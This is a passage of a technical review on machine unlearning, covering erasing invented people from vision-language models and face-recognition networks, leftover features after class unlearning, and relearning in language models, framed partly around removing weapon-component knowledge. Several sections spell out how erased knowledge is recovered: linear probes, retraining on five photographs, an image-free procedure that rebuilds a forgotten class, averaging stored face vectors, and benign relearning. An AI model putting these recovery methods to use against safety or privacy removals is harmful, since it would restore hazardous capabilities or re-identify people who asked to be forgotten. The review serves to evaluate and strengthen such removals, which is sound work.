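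Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*, built FIUBench from 400 computer-generated faces. They paired each face at random with personal details, a health record and a criminal history, and used GPT-4o to write 20 questions and answers about each person, 8,000 in all. Before LLaVA was taught this material, its answers contained only 3.4% of the private keywords. In the standard test, the model must then forget 5% of the people. Ma and colleagues count this as successful if the model loses the private facts about them but can still describe their faces.

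The table shows results for a small version of LLaVA. The leakage score comes from a membership-inference test, which uses the probabilities of the least likely words in an answer to judge whether the model was trained on the facts. The general score averages several measures of how well the model still performs on ordinary tasks and on people it was not meant to forget.

| Version of the model | Private keywords in answers | Leakage score | General score |
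|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, never taught the forgotten people | 13.3 | 12.3 | 88.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.0 | 13.0 | 42.5 |
| Training to refuse | 6.9 | 64.2 | 64.5 |

Training to refuse does best on the keyword count, but its high leakage score indicates that the facts remain in the model. Gradient ascent comes close to the reference on both measures of forgetting, but it cuts the general score by about half.

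Ma and colleagues also combined gradient ascent with training on retained people, and applied this method to different components, alone or in pairs. Retraining only the connector lowered the leakage score to 12.6. The vision encoder hadn't changed, so it could still distinguish the forgotten faces.

FIUBench has one picture per person, so it can't show whether a model would still name someone in a new photograph. It is also an easy test of collateral loss, because Ma and colleagues grouped similar faces and kept only one from each group to make the set varied. This removed most of the lookalikes that unlearning might affect by mistake.

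### MLLMU-Bench and later tests

MLLMU-Bench has 500 invented people and 153 real public figures. *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports that each person has at least seven questions about a picture and seven in text alone, and that the benchmark also tests forgotten people on alternative pictures. The public figures are used to check whether unlearning has damaged what the model knew about real people. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) says the standard forget sets contain 25, 50 and 75 people. *CUSE* (2026) lists three kinds of task: classification, written answers and filling in blanks.

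Two later benchmarks test more of what a developer would want to know. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) introduced S-MLLMUn Bench, which uses the same picture to test both knowledge of private facts and ordinary perception. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced IDUnlearn-Bench, which has 24 images of each person and 4,860 test questions.

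| Benchmark | Invented people | Distinctive test |
|---|---|---|
| FIUBench | 400 | Attempts to detect or extract private facts |
| CLEAR | 200 | Naming people, using a set of 3,700 images |
| MLLMU-Bench | 500 | Alternative pictures of forgotten people |
| S-MLLMUn Bench | 1,000 | Private facts and perception from the same picture |
| IDUnlearn-Bench | 60 | Matching, and working back from a fact to a person |

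Testing whether a model can work back from a fact to a person matters because the model can lose the link in one direction only. Sun and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on facts it could recall in both directions before unlearning. Afterwards, it gave the fact in 40% of cases when asked about the person, but still identified the person from the fact in every case.

Erasure can carry over to new photographs, at least for invented people. Lee and colleagues used another benchmark, ReMem, which combines unseen pictures with reworded questions. Before unlearning, LLaVA-1.5 answered 93% of these questions correctly. MMUnlearner, which selects the visual or textual knowledge to change, lowered this to 24%, while the model still answered 96% of questions about retained people correctly. With Lee and colleagues' own method, the model scored 45% on the unseen pictures and 77% on retained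 people, but the method didn't need the retained people's pictures during removal. It changes only the vision encoder, so any textual knowledge about the person stays in the model.

### MIP-Editor

MIP-Editor, the method in *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, looks for the neurons that carry information about the people to be forgotten. It searches for one path of neurons through the feed-forward layers of the vision encoder and another through those of the language model.

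To score a path in the language model, the method raises its neurons' activity from zero to the normal level in small steps. At each step it calculates the gradient, which is how strongly the probability of the right answer responds to a small change in those neurons. It then adds up the gradients and weights them by the neurons' normal activity. Using several steps helps because an important neuron may have little further effect once the answer's probability is close to 1. In the vision encoder, the method squares the gradients before adding them, so positive and negative effects can't cancel out.

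Testing every possible path would take too long, so the method picks the highest-scoring neuron in the first layer, then the neuron in the next layer that gives the extended path the highest score, and so on.

Next, it sets the chosen neurons to zero and retrains only those neurons with a version of RMU and examples from the retain set, which help repair the damage.

The table gives accuracy on questions about pictures, before and after the model forgot 5% of the people.

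| Model and benchmark | Forgotten people | Retained people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MLLMU-Bench | 39.2% → 4.8% | 37.7% → 58.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MLLMU-Bench | 56.8% → 38.4% | 51.6% → 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, CLEAR | 72.3% → 3.2% | 73.4% → 24.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLEAR | 44.7% → 6.4% | 43.5% → 52.7% |

The paper's headline figures, 87.75% forgetting and a 54.26% improvement in retention, are relative changes calculated from the first row. The improvement in retention probably comes from the extra training on retained people. Results in the other rows are weaker. LLaVA lost only a third of its accuracy on forgotten people in MLLMU-Bench, and Qwen lost two-thirds of its accuracy on retained people in CLEAR. On MLLMU-Bench's text questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 49.6% to 9.6% for forgotten people and from 47.2% to 36.8% for retained ones.

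Erasing recognition of a person seems to require editing both paths. Qwen still answered 36% of picture questions about forgotten people when the researchers edited only the language path, and 32% when they edited only the visual path. These results fit the idea that facts about a person can reach the answer in more than one way. They aren't good evidence that each person has a separate path, because the method retrains the chosen neurons to keep other people recognisable. The researchers scored only the forget and retain sets, and did not test unseen photographs, lookalikes or relearning.

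### Learning from pictures and erasing with words

Whether a model learned about someone from pictures or from descriptions also affects what will erase that knowledge. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, invented 100 people and made 100 pictures and 100 descriptions of each for training. They taught one copy of the model Gemma-3-4B to name the people from pictures and another to name them from descriptions. They held back one picture and one description of each person for testing.

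Knowledge transferred better from pictures to descriptions than from descriptions to pictures. In a later experiment using the same data, models that had learned the names from pictures named everyone in the new pictures and 62–68% of people from the new descriptions. Models that had learned the names from descriptions named everyone from the new descriptions, but only about 35% of people from pictures.

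The researchers then tried to erase the names. Gradient ascent damaged the model too much, so they instead continued training with each person assigned a different name. When this training used the same form the model had learned the names from, whether pictures or descriptions, accuracy fell by similar amounts for both. But when a model that had learned from pictures was retrained on descriptions, it mostly stopped naming people from descriptions and still named them from pictures. A model that had learned from descriptions and was retrained on pictures kept much of its ability to name people from descriptions.

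A developer who wants a model to stop naming someone in photographs therefore probably needs photographs of that person. However, Wen and colleagues may not have tested face recognition. Their published prompt for the image generator lists characteristics such as a pink shirt, long red hair and a mountain background. The prompt doesn't ensure that two pictures of one invented person show the same face, so the model may have learned to identify the person by their outfit.

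### Matching in vision-language models

IDUnlearn-Bench tests matching more directly, by having the model judge whether two pieces of evidence, such as two photographs, belong to the same person. Sun and colleagues applied three versions of MMUnlearner to the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. The model's success rate at identifying the people it was meant to forget fell from 68% to between 33% and 41%, but the share of matching pairs it confirmed rose from 43% to between 70% and 93%. Sun and colleagues interpret this as evidence that reducing one privacy risk can increase another.

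A simpler explanation for at least part of the rise is that the model became more likely to answer yes about anyone. Every pair in this test is a true match, so a model that always answers yes scores 100%. Confirmations also rose for retained people, from 34% to between 54% and 74%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, one version of the method instead cut confirmations, from 65% to 10% for forgotten people and from 52% to 6% for retained ones. Neither result shows that unlearning removed the ability to match one particular person.

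### Erasing people from face-recognition networks

Dedicated face-recognition networks match faces by turning each photograph into a vector. Training moves vectors of the same person closer together and those of different people further apart. The system accepts two photographs as a match if the similarity of their vectors is above a set threshold. To identify someone, it compares their photograph with a gallery of stored ones.

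Such a network can match people it never trained on. *Damnatio Memoriae* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn et al., 2026) trained one on 100,000 people and tested it on 1,000 others. At a threshold that wrongly accepts one in 10,000 pairs of different people, it matched 91.2% of pairs showing the same person on separate occasions. So the usual standard for unlearning, a model retrained without the person's pictures, is too weak here, because the retrained network would still match the person's face. The standard does suit the removal of a name, which a model can't guess.

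Removing someone from a fixed list of names is much easier. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) reports that methods with access to the retained data could readily match a retrained model when forgetting one of 200 people. However, a network that no longer names someone correctly can still match photographs of them. In *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (2025), Zakharov had a network forget ten celebrities and tested it on photographs not used for the forgetting. Training with random names lowered the network's accuracy at classifying the celebrities from 98.2% to 0%. But when it searched a gallery containing other photographs of them, the closest result was still the right person 98.2% of the time, the same as before.

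Zakharov's own method instead pushes apart the vectors of each forgotten person's photographs. The top result then showed the right person in about 66% of searches, or 56% after Zakharov added 75,000 pictures of other people to the gallery. Near-duplicate photographs explain some of the remaining correct matches.

Öztürk and colleagues went further by giving every photograph of a forgotten person its own target direction, nearly at right angles to all the others. They used 80% of each person's photographs for this and kept the rest for testing. The table shows how many genuine pairs the network still matched at the one-in-10,000 threshold.

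| Photographs compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Two that the method had used | 91.2% | 0.0% |
| One used and one new | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| Two new | 91.2% | 10.6% |

With a looser threshold that accepts one false match in 100, the network still matched 38% of pairs of new photographs. It is harder to erase a network's recognition of a person in new photographs than in the photographs the developer has.

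Two more general methods failed this test. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with training on retained people, raised the share of matched pairs among the photographs it used from 91.2% to 99.8%. The method from *CURE* (2025) erases people without needing their names, but Öztürk and colleagues' version reduced correct identification of retained people in a gallery from 90% to 14%.

None of these studies tests siblings or other close lookalikes. The nearest evidence is about how often the network confuses forgotten people with each other. Öztürk and colleagues tried one method that pushes each photograph away from the person's average vector. The network then matched 26.5% of pairs showing two different forgotten people, though the threshold should have allowed only 0.01%. Someone who asked a company to forget them could then be mistaken for someone else who made the same request. The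 method with separate target directions avoided this problem.

Less work has been done on CLIP-type encoders. Sun and colleagues describe one benchmark, SALMUBench, which mainly tests whether a model links invented people to their attributes. The key-value method described earlier left its image encoder unchanged, so the encoder's vectors could still be used to match photographs of the removed celebrity as well as before.

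### Whether a gallery would still identify the person

Existing methods for vision-language models mainly affect linking. They try to preserve perception, and nobody has shown that they selectively remove matching. Changing one model also has no effect on another, so a separate face-matching system with labelled photographs of the person would still identify them. The stranger on the train could run the passenger's photograph through any unaltered face-recognition network, including one that had never trained on the passenger.

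The answer changes if the gallery's operator alters the matching network itself. Öztürk and colleagues searched a gallery of 53,000 people, with a threshold that returned a false result in one of every 10,000 searches for someone who wasn't there. When the gallery held new photographs of the forgotten people, altering the network reduced correct identifications of them from 68% to 2%, but also reduced those of retained people from 90% to 69%. With a larger transformer network, identification fell from 64% to 4% for forgotten people and only from 100% to 98% for retained people.

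Even then, old records can help undo the erasure. An operator who already knows which photographs belong to a forgotten person can average the vectors of those photographs and compare a new photograph's vector with the average. For the method with fixed target directions, this raised the share of new photographs accepted from 1% to 27% in one-to-one comparisons, at a threshold of one false match in 1,000. For a similar method that learns its targets during training, the share rose from 12% to 95%. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that operators must also delete the old linked records. For someone in hiding, that deletion may matter more than any change to the network, since a match reveals a name only if a stored photograph is labelled with one.

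## What remains in image classifiers after a class is unlearned

An image classifier can stop identifying a class correctly while keeping all the visual knowledge it used to do so. Suppose the classifier's final layer receives three features for each picture and stores a row of three weights for each class. Each class's score is the dot product of its row and the picture's features, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose also that a photograph of a rifle has the features (5, 1, 0).

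| Class | Row of weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | (1, 0, 0) | 5 |
| Drill | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Teapot | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

If a developer deletes the rifle row, the classifier labels this photograph a drill. Accuracy on rifles falls to 0% and accuracy on the other classes doesn't drop, but the photograph's features are still (5, 1, 0). Someone with the weights and a few rifle photographs could average the features of those photographs, scale the result suitably, and use it as a new row.

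*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) tested a shortcut that changes no weights and blocks the forgotten class's score whenever the model runs. On CIFAR-10, a standard network (ResNet-18) with this shortcut scored 0% on the forgotten class and 86.8% on the others. A network retrained without the class scored 0% and 86.0%, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the shortcut from retraining.

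None of the classifiers in this section has experts or a router. They are useful because researchers can afford to train a reference model for them, which large models usually lack.

### Accuracy at the output and by probe

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) ran several published unlearning methods twice, once on the whole network and once on the final layer only. Changing only the final layer usually worked about as well. One method, for example, trains the network to give random wrong labels to pictures of the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy on that class to 0% either way, and accuracy on the other classes was 92.9% after changing the whole network and 93.4% after changing only the final layer.

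They explain this with neural collapse, a pattern that appears when a classifier trains until it makes almost no mistakes on its training pictures. The features of each class gather tightly around their average, and the class's row in the final layer comes to point in the same direction. If the features stay fixed, gradient ascent raises the loss on the forgotten class most by turning that class's row to point the opposite way. The class's pictures then match their own row as badly as possible, but their features still form a tight cluster.

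To see what was left in the features, Gao and colleagues froze each network and trained a probe on pictures from all the classes, with their true labels. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) did the same with a partly different set of methods. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on a single forgotten class of CIFAR-10 in both studies.

| Study | Version of the network | Output | Probe |
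|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| | Retrained without the class | 0% | 77.4% |
| | Random labels | 0% | 92.5% |
| | SalUn (random labels, selected weights only) | 0% | 92.6% |
| | SCRUB (moves away from the original's answers on the class) | 0% | 74.8% |
| | NegGrad+ (gradient ascent plus training on the retain set) | 0% | 67.1% |
| Yong and colleagues | Original | 98.7% | 98.2% |
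| | Retrained without the class | 0% | 45.1% |
| | SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% |
| | SSD (shrinks the weights most important to the class) | 0% | 70.2% |
| | Amnesiac (relabels the class's pictures) | 0% | 74.7% |
| | POUR-P (edits the final features) | 0% | 83.4% |

### What a probe score should be compared with

The most surprising figure in the table is 77.4%, because that network was trained without any labelled pictures of the class. The features it learned for nine other kinds of animal and vehicle were good enough for a probe to separate the tenth. Some of the learning also happens in the probe, which is trained on labelled pictures of the forgotten class.

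A high probe score doesn't by itself mean that unlearning failed. In Gao and colleagues' study, a probe recovers 75% of the forgotten class after SCRUB, but slightly more from the retrained network. Random labels and SalUn score 15 points above the retrained network, and that excess is the evidence of leftover knowledge. On CIFAR-100, with one of 100 classes forgotten, the retrained network scores 85.2%, higher than every unlearned network and even the original, so the probe gives no sign of leftover knowledge there.

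The reference score falls when more classes are removed at once. It was 60.9% when Gao and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-100 classes from two related groups, and 30.4% when they removed 20 of Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes. In the Tiny ImageNet case, the unlearning methods left probe scores of 55–64%, far above the reference. The lower reference is mildly encouraging for removing weapon components as a group. A network that has never seen any of the components may have worse features for them than one that has seen all but one, so the best achievable removal would give more protection.

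Reference scores from different studies aren't interchangeable. For one class of CIFAR-10 and the same type of network, Yong and colleagues got 45%, Gao and colleagues got 77%, and Habbati, Merlo and colleagues got 92% in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026). Differences in how the probes were trained probably explain part of the spread. Yong and colleagues trained theirs for only ten passes through the data at a low learning rate, which gives a weaker probe. Readers can learn very little from a developer's probe score unless it comes with a reference score measured in the same way.

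In *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call the difference between the two probe scores the forgetting gap. They studied systems in which several organisations each process part of an input and share the resulting features, which exposes the features even if nobody publishes the model. The gap reached 15.4 percentage points. When the forget set was a random sample of pictures instead of a class, the probe did no better than guessing. That is weak evidence of successful forgetting, because randomly chosen pictures have nothing in common for a probe to find. Photographs of one private person behave like a class for this purpose, because they share a subject.

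How much of a class a test recovers also depends on the number of labelled pictures it uses. Habbati and colleagues compared the probe with a test that averages the features of five pictures of the forgotten class and checks whether other pictures of the class lie close to that average. On CIFAR-10, this test recovered 93% of the class after SalUn, compared with 42% for the retrained network and 26% for an untrained one. A full probe gave 98% after SalUn and 92% for the retrained network. With many labels, a probe can build almost any class out of general features, which hides the advantage of a network that had already learned the class. Removal is judged by how hard the class is to recover, so the five-picture test is more informative, at least on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it found no difference between SalUn and retraining.

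### Relearning from five pictures

A probe doesn't change the network, but someone who wants an ability back can retrain the network. Yong and colleagues retrained each network on five pictures of the forgotten class and counted the training passes needed for it to recognise 90% of new pictures of that class.

| Network | Runs that succeeded | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes afterwards |
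|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD and POUR-D hid the class more than they removed it, since both networks relearned it sooner than the retrained network did and kept more of their other abilities. SCRUB's quick recovery doesn't show that the class was hidden, because a network that gets every other class wrong may be giving the same answer for every image.

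This order does not match the probe scores. SSD and POUR-D both scored 70.2%, but POUR-D recovered in about half the time, while Amnesiac scored higher than either and never recovered. Similarity to a retrained network was no better at predicting recovery. Yong and colleagues compared each network's features for the forgotten class with those of ten retrained networks, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. Amnesiac scored 0.09 and SSD 0.60, compared with 0.80 for a typical retrained network. A large difference from a retrained network therefore does not always make the class easier to recover.

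### Recovery from retained data

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) showed that training an image classifier on the retain set alone can reverse the unlearning of particular examples, according to *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026). Similarly, ordinary instruction training of REX's language models restored biology scores that the cleanup step had lowered.

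This matters because a developer or an innocent customer may well continue training a model on ordinary data after a removal. But the result concerns individual examples and doesn't carry over directly to whole classes. If one photograph of a cat is forgotten, the retain set still contains other cats, and more training on them pulls the forgotten photograph back towards the right label. If the whole class is removed, no retained picture has its label. For this reason, Habbati and colleagues expected to recover none of the forgotten class in a test that retrains only the final layer on retained classes. Weapon components in a vision-language model fall somewhere between these cases, because ordinary captions and manuals may still contain their names even if nobody supplies the photographs.

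### Recovery without any pictures

Dehghani and colleagues went further and restored classes using no images at all. Their procedure needs only the unlearned network's weights and the knowledge of which class is missing:

1. Generate a large number of random feature vectors and pass them through the final layer, which assigns each to one of the classes.
2. For each retained class, keep the vectors that the layer assigns most confidently and the same number of those it assigns least confidently.
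3. Label the confident vectors with their assigned class and the doubtful ones with the forgotten class.
4. Retrain the final layer on both sets and leave the rest of the network alone.

The doubtful vectors lie near the boundaries between retained classes, where pictures of the forgotten class also tend to fall once their own label is gone. The vectors don't have to resemble real features closely. Dehghani and colleagues proved that the vectors push the final layer in the right direction if their average points roughly the same way as the average features of the forgotten class. The proof covers a single training step, so it explains why the procedure can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

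The table shows ResNet-18's average accuracy on forgotten classes before and after this procedure. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate an incompetent network on the forget set and a competent one on the rest of the data.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0% → 33% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 39% |
| DELETE | 0% → 95% | 0% → 61% | 0% → 34% |
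| Bad Teacher | 1% → 96% | 0% → 97% | 3% → 44% |
| SalUn | 8% → 81% | 0% → 36% | 0% → 23% |
| SCRUB | 0% → 33% | 1% → 75% | 0% → 36% |

DELETE's result on CIFAR-10 is close to full recovery, and accuracy on the other classes fell only from 95% to 91%. The method's training targets may help explain why so much survived. In *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) take the original network's probabilities for a picture of the forgotten class, set the forgotten class to zero, scale up the rest and train the network to reproduce them. If the original gave a picture 0.90 for rifle, 0.06 for drill and 0.04 for teapot, the new targets are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. This protects the retained classes well and needs no pictures of them. But the network learns to give rifles a characteristic mixture of drill and teapot, and a new final layer could use that mixture to identify rifles.

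The retrained network also learns to recognise a third or more of a class it never saw, so comparing methods with it matters as much here as it does for probes. On CIFAR-10, DELETE, Bad Teacher and SalUn exceed the retrained network by a wide margin, but SCRUB does not. On Tiny ImageNet, only two of the ten methods that Dehghani and colleagues tested had a higher average than the retrained network. They emphasise the worst result for any class, which is reasonable for a security audit but makes the methods look more alike and more vulnerable than the averages do.

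Dehghani and colleagues recovered more with an existing attack that uses five real photographs of the forgotten class to rebuild its row. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack recovered 4% of the class on average from the retrained network and between 37% and 86% from the unlearned ones. Someone with five photographs of a weapon part would therefore gain far more from a network that had unlearned the part than from one never trained on it.

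Recovering removed classes without pictures is also harder when several are missing, because there is no way to tell which missing class a random vector should belong to. After DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 classes together, the procedure recovered nothing. A developer who removed fifty kinds of weapon component at once would be less exposed to this attack, but no less exposed to one that uses photographs.

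### Whether it matters which weights change

SalUn is designed to improve on random labels by changing only the weights that matter most to the forgotten class. It calculates how strongly each weight affects the error on that class and trains only the top half. This loosely resembles choosing a category's experts and leaving the others alone.

Habbati and colleagues tested whether SalUn's selection of weights makes a difference. They ran the same training on the weights SalUn selected, on a random half of the weights, and on all the weights, for ten classes and three random starting points. All three brought accuracy on the forgotten class to 0%. The five-picture test then recovered 93.2%, 93.9% and 93.6% of the class, and the probe results differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Choosing weights by a different measure of importance gave the same outcome.

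The weights SalUn selected had little to do with the class it was meant to forget. Habbati and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. Two random selections of half the weights would overlap by 0.33. SalUn's selections for two different CIFAR-10 classes overlapped by 0.397, and its selection for one class overlapped by 0.395 with a selection made from the retained images.

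Before any selection, about 92% of the training signal for forgetting, measured by squared gradient, was in the last part of the network. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers froze the final block and the output layer, which hold three-quarters of the weights, and trained only the earlier layers. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, and on CIFAR-10 a probe still recovered 97% of it, compared with 98% after SalUn. Training almost any part of the network could produce the wrong answers, but it did not destroy the features in any part.

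The results of the five-picture test depended on which layers were changed. On CIFAR-100, the test recovered 59% of the class after changes to early layers and 26% after SalUn, which matched the retrained network. The probe found the class 92% of the time in both cases and 87% in the retrained network. SalUn's changes to late layers had moved the class's features enough to make a simple average less useful for recognizing the class, but had not made the class any harder to separate. A developer who used only the five-picture test would have mistaken SalUn's result for complete removal.

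Developers choosing a route for category-level routing may face the same problem, because experts that look important for weapon components may be important for everything. A developer can check by selecting experts for kitchen tools in the same way and measuring how much the two lists overlap, then by deleting the same number of random experts from the same layers. REX's added experts passed a similar random-deletion check on text. Location can matter when it is known, as Boglioni and colleagues found with personal details, but SalUn's locations were guesses, and its training objective only rewarded wrong labels. Deleting an expert at least removes its weights from the model, but it does no more than random labels to remove information about the category from the remaining layers.

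### Erasing directions inside the network

Other methods act on the features directly. Hatami and colleagues' method, DAMP, works through five stages of a network and edits the weights that read each stage's features:

1. Average the features of each class, using the original network.
2. Take the forgotten class's average and subtract everything that a combination of the retained classes' averages can reproduce. What remains is the direction peculiar to the forgotten class.
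3. Change the next layer's weights so that it responds less to that direction.

Suppose drills average (4, 0, 0), teapots (0, 4, 0) and rifles (3, 1, 2). Drills and teapots can account for the first two numbers, so the direction to erase is the third. The strength of the edit, α, ranges from 0 to 1 and increases with depth and with how well a probe can separate the forgotten class at that stage. If the probe is 90% accurate at the third of five stages, α is (2 × 0.9 − 1) × 3/5, or 0.48, and the next layer treats an average rifle as (3, 1, 1.04). With α = 1, it would treat the rifle as (3, 1, 0), which looks mostly like a drill.

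DAMP's edit needs no further training. On ResNet-18, it reduced accuracy on a single forgotten class to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes rose from 84.8% to 86.2% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 53.4% to 52.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Hatami and colleagues also scored each method by how much harder it made the forgotten class to detect inside the network, minus the damage to the retained classes. DAMP scored closer to retraining than the other methods they tested did.

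However, the edit can lower accuracy on the retained classes. Removing ten Tiny ImageNet classes from a small five-layer network cut accuracy on the other 190 from 54.8% to 34.7%, while ResNet-18 lost only about one percentage point in the same test. A likely reason is that the small network's last layer has only 128 features, so the 190 retained classes can use up every independent direction and leave none that belongs only to the forgotten classes. SafeDetect hit a similar limit in an attempt to protect thousands of classes in an object detector. DAMP's formula is supposed to remove the need for tuning, but α was raised by hand in some experiments.

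The edit is also incomplete because it removes only the part of a class that retained classes can't reproduce. If no drill or teapot produces the mixture (3, 1, 0), a new final layer could learn to classify that mixture as "rifle". DAMP also assumes that a class's average describes it reasonably well, which the DAMP paper acknowledges may fail for classes that vary a lot. For example, the side and end views of a rifle bolt might need separate directions.

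Gao and colleagues proposed keeping each class's row in the final layer equal to the average of that class's features throughout unlearning. Training then has to change the features to lower accuracy on the forgotten class, because it can't just rotate the row away from them. They combined this with UNSIR, a method that damages the class using specially generated noise and then repairs the rest. A probe on CIFAR-10 then recovered only 31% of the forgotten class, compared with 85% for UNSIR alone and 77% for the retrained network. Accuracy on the other classes was 91.8%, about two points below the original.

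A result below the reference is particularly interesting for weapon components, because a network that never saw them may still be able to learn them too easily. But the constraint also keeps the network from reaching 0% at the output. With UNSIR, the network still named 13% of the forgotten pictures correctly. When Gao and colleagues applied the same constraint to random labels, it named 81% correctly, so it had hardly forgotten the class. The constraint covers only the last set of features, and earlier layers may still separate the class. Working on features may let a method remove more, but its designers still have to show that it did. POUR-P, another method that edits the last features, left a probe score of 83% in Yong and colleagues' test, far above their reference of 45%.

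### From small classifiers to large models

Experiments on CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels on each side, are still relevant to developers of large models. Small networks train quickly enough that Yong and colleagues could train ten reference networks to see how much retraining varies by chance, and Habbati and colleagues could repeat each condition thirty times. Nobody does that with a model that takes months to train. One clear example is also enough to establish the central finding. If accuracy can fall to 0% while the features stay intact in a small network, 0% accuracy in a large one doesn't rule out the same thing.

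The size of the effect and the ranking of methods, however, change even between small datasets. Without using any images, Dehghani and colleagues recovered far more from the network unlearned with SalUn than from the retrained network on CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Yong and colleagues found that SCRUB, which had looked close to retraining under their probe, forgot less reliably on larger datasets and in larger networks. There is little reason to expect either method's score to hold for a model with billions of parameters, and Habbati and colleagues caution that transformers may concentrate the training signal differently.

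The classes are also unlike the targets a developer would care about. One class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so forgetting it changes a large part of what the network has learned, while weapon components are rare in training data. Airplanes and frogs are easy to tell apart, but a firing pin may differ from a harmless steel pin only by a groove that wouldn't show in a 32×32-pixel image. A vision-language model also has no single output row for "firing pin" that a developer could delete, and a user may be able to get the same answer by describing the part instead of naming it.

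The reference problem is probably worse for larger models. An encoder with features as good as CLIP's might need only a few labelled photographs to recognise a firing pin, even if it had been trained without any images of one.

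## Relearning in language and vision-language models

A model that no longer names a weapon part may start naming it again after a little more training, either because the training retaught it the name or because the developer had only suppressed the knowledge. Researchers first worked out how to tell these explanations apart in language models.

### Recovering facts by training on other facts

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) had a model unlearn a set of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years in which various events happened. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of those facts and tested it on the rest. The retraining data didn't contain the answers to the test questions, so if the model answered many more of them correctly than it would by guessing, the knowledge must still have been in its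 weights.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods, including RMU. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing alone scores 25% on four-option questions. For example, if the original model scored 70% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88% would put the unlearned model at 61.6%, which is 81% of the original's score above chance.

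Retraining brought back most of the forgotten years even when unlearning with RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

The results differed for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so the model's accuracy was too. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, and they warn that tests on such facts may make unlearning look more durable than it is. FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench both teach models about invented people by fine-tuning, so the warning applies to much of the evidence on erasing people from vision-language models.

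Retraining a model on half of the erased items and testing it on the rest works better for people than for weapon components. One stranger's name reveals nothing about another's, but photographs of firing pins would teach a model something about other small machined parts. If it then recognised those parts, the tester couldn't be sure that it had known them before the retraining.

### Benign relearning

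Benign relearning is the return of erased content after training on harmless data that doesn't contain it. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, showed this in language models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. They retrained the models on general public information about the same subjects, after checking that this information didn't answer the test questions. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. In one set of tests, the original model averaged 5.9, three unlearning methods lowered the average to 1.0–1.7, and retraining raised it to 5.1–5.2. Someone without access to the weights could do the same if the company running the model lets customers fine-tune it.

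A simpler experiment suggests why this happens. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next, they retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model again wrote the pair in every test if the original lists had repeated it seven times, but never if it had occurred only once. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the association between them. Rifle bolts and barrels often appear together too, so harmless training on barrels might help restore knowledge of bolts.

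Training on unrelated data has sometimes restored unlearned knowledge in language models. In the experiment with names, gibberish restored the pair in 9% of tests. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that the forget set restored knowledge fastest, and that the retain set and unrelated data restored it gradually. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few erased or related samples fully restored the knowledge and unrelated samples did not, although training on biology also brought back knowledge of computer security. In Jin and colleagues' REX models, training on ordinary instruction data largely reversed the cleanup step but not the effect of deleting experts, which is one of the better arguments for deletion.

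### Similarity of form

Some of the disagreement may come from considering the topic of the retraining data but not its phrasing. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) had a language model unlearn ten of the 200 invented authors in a benchmark, then tested whether it could give their full names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on other questions about the same ten authors restored none of the names, even though the retraining data contained them. Retraining on questions that asked for the full names of different authors quickly restored the erased names.

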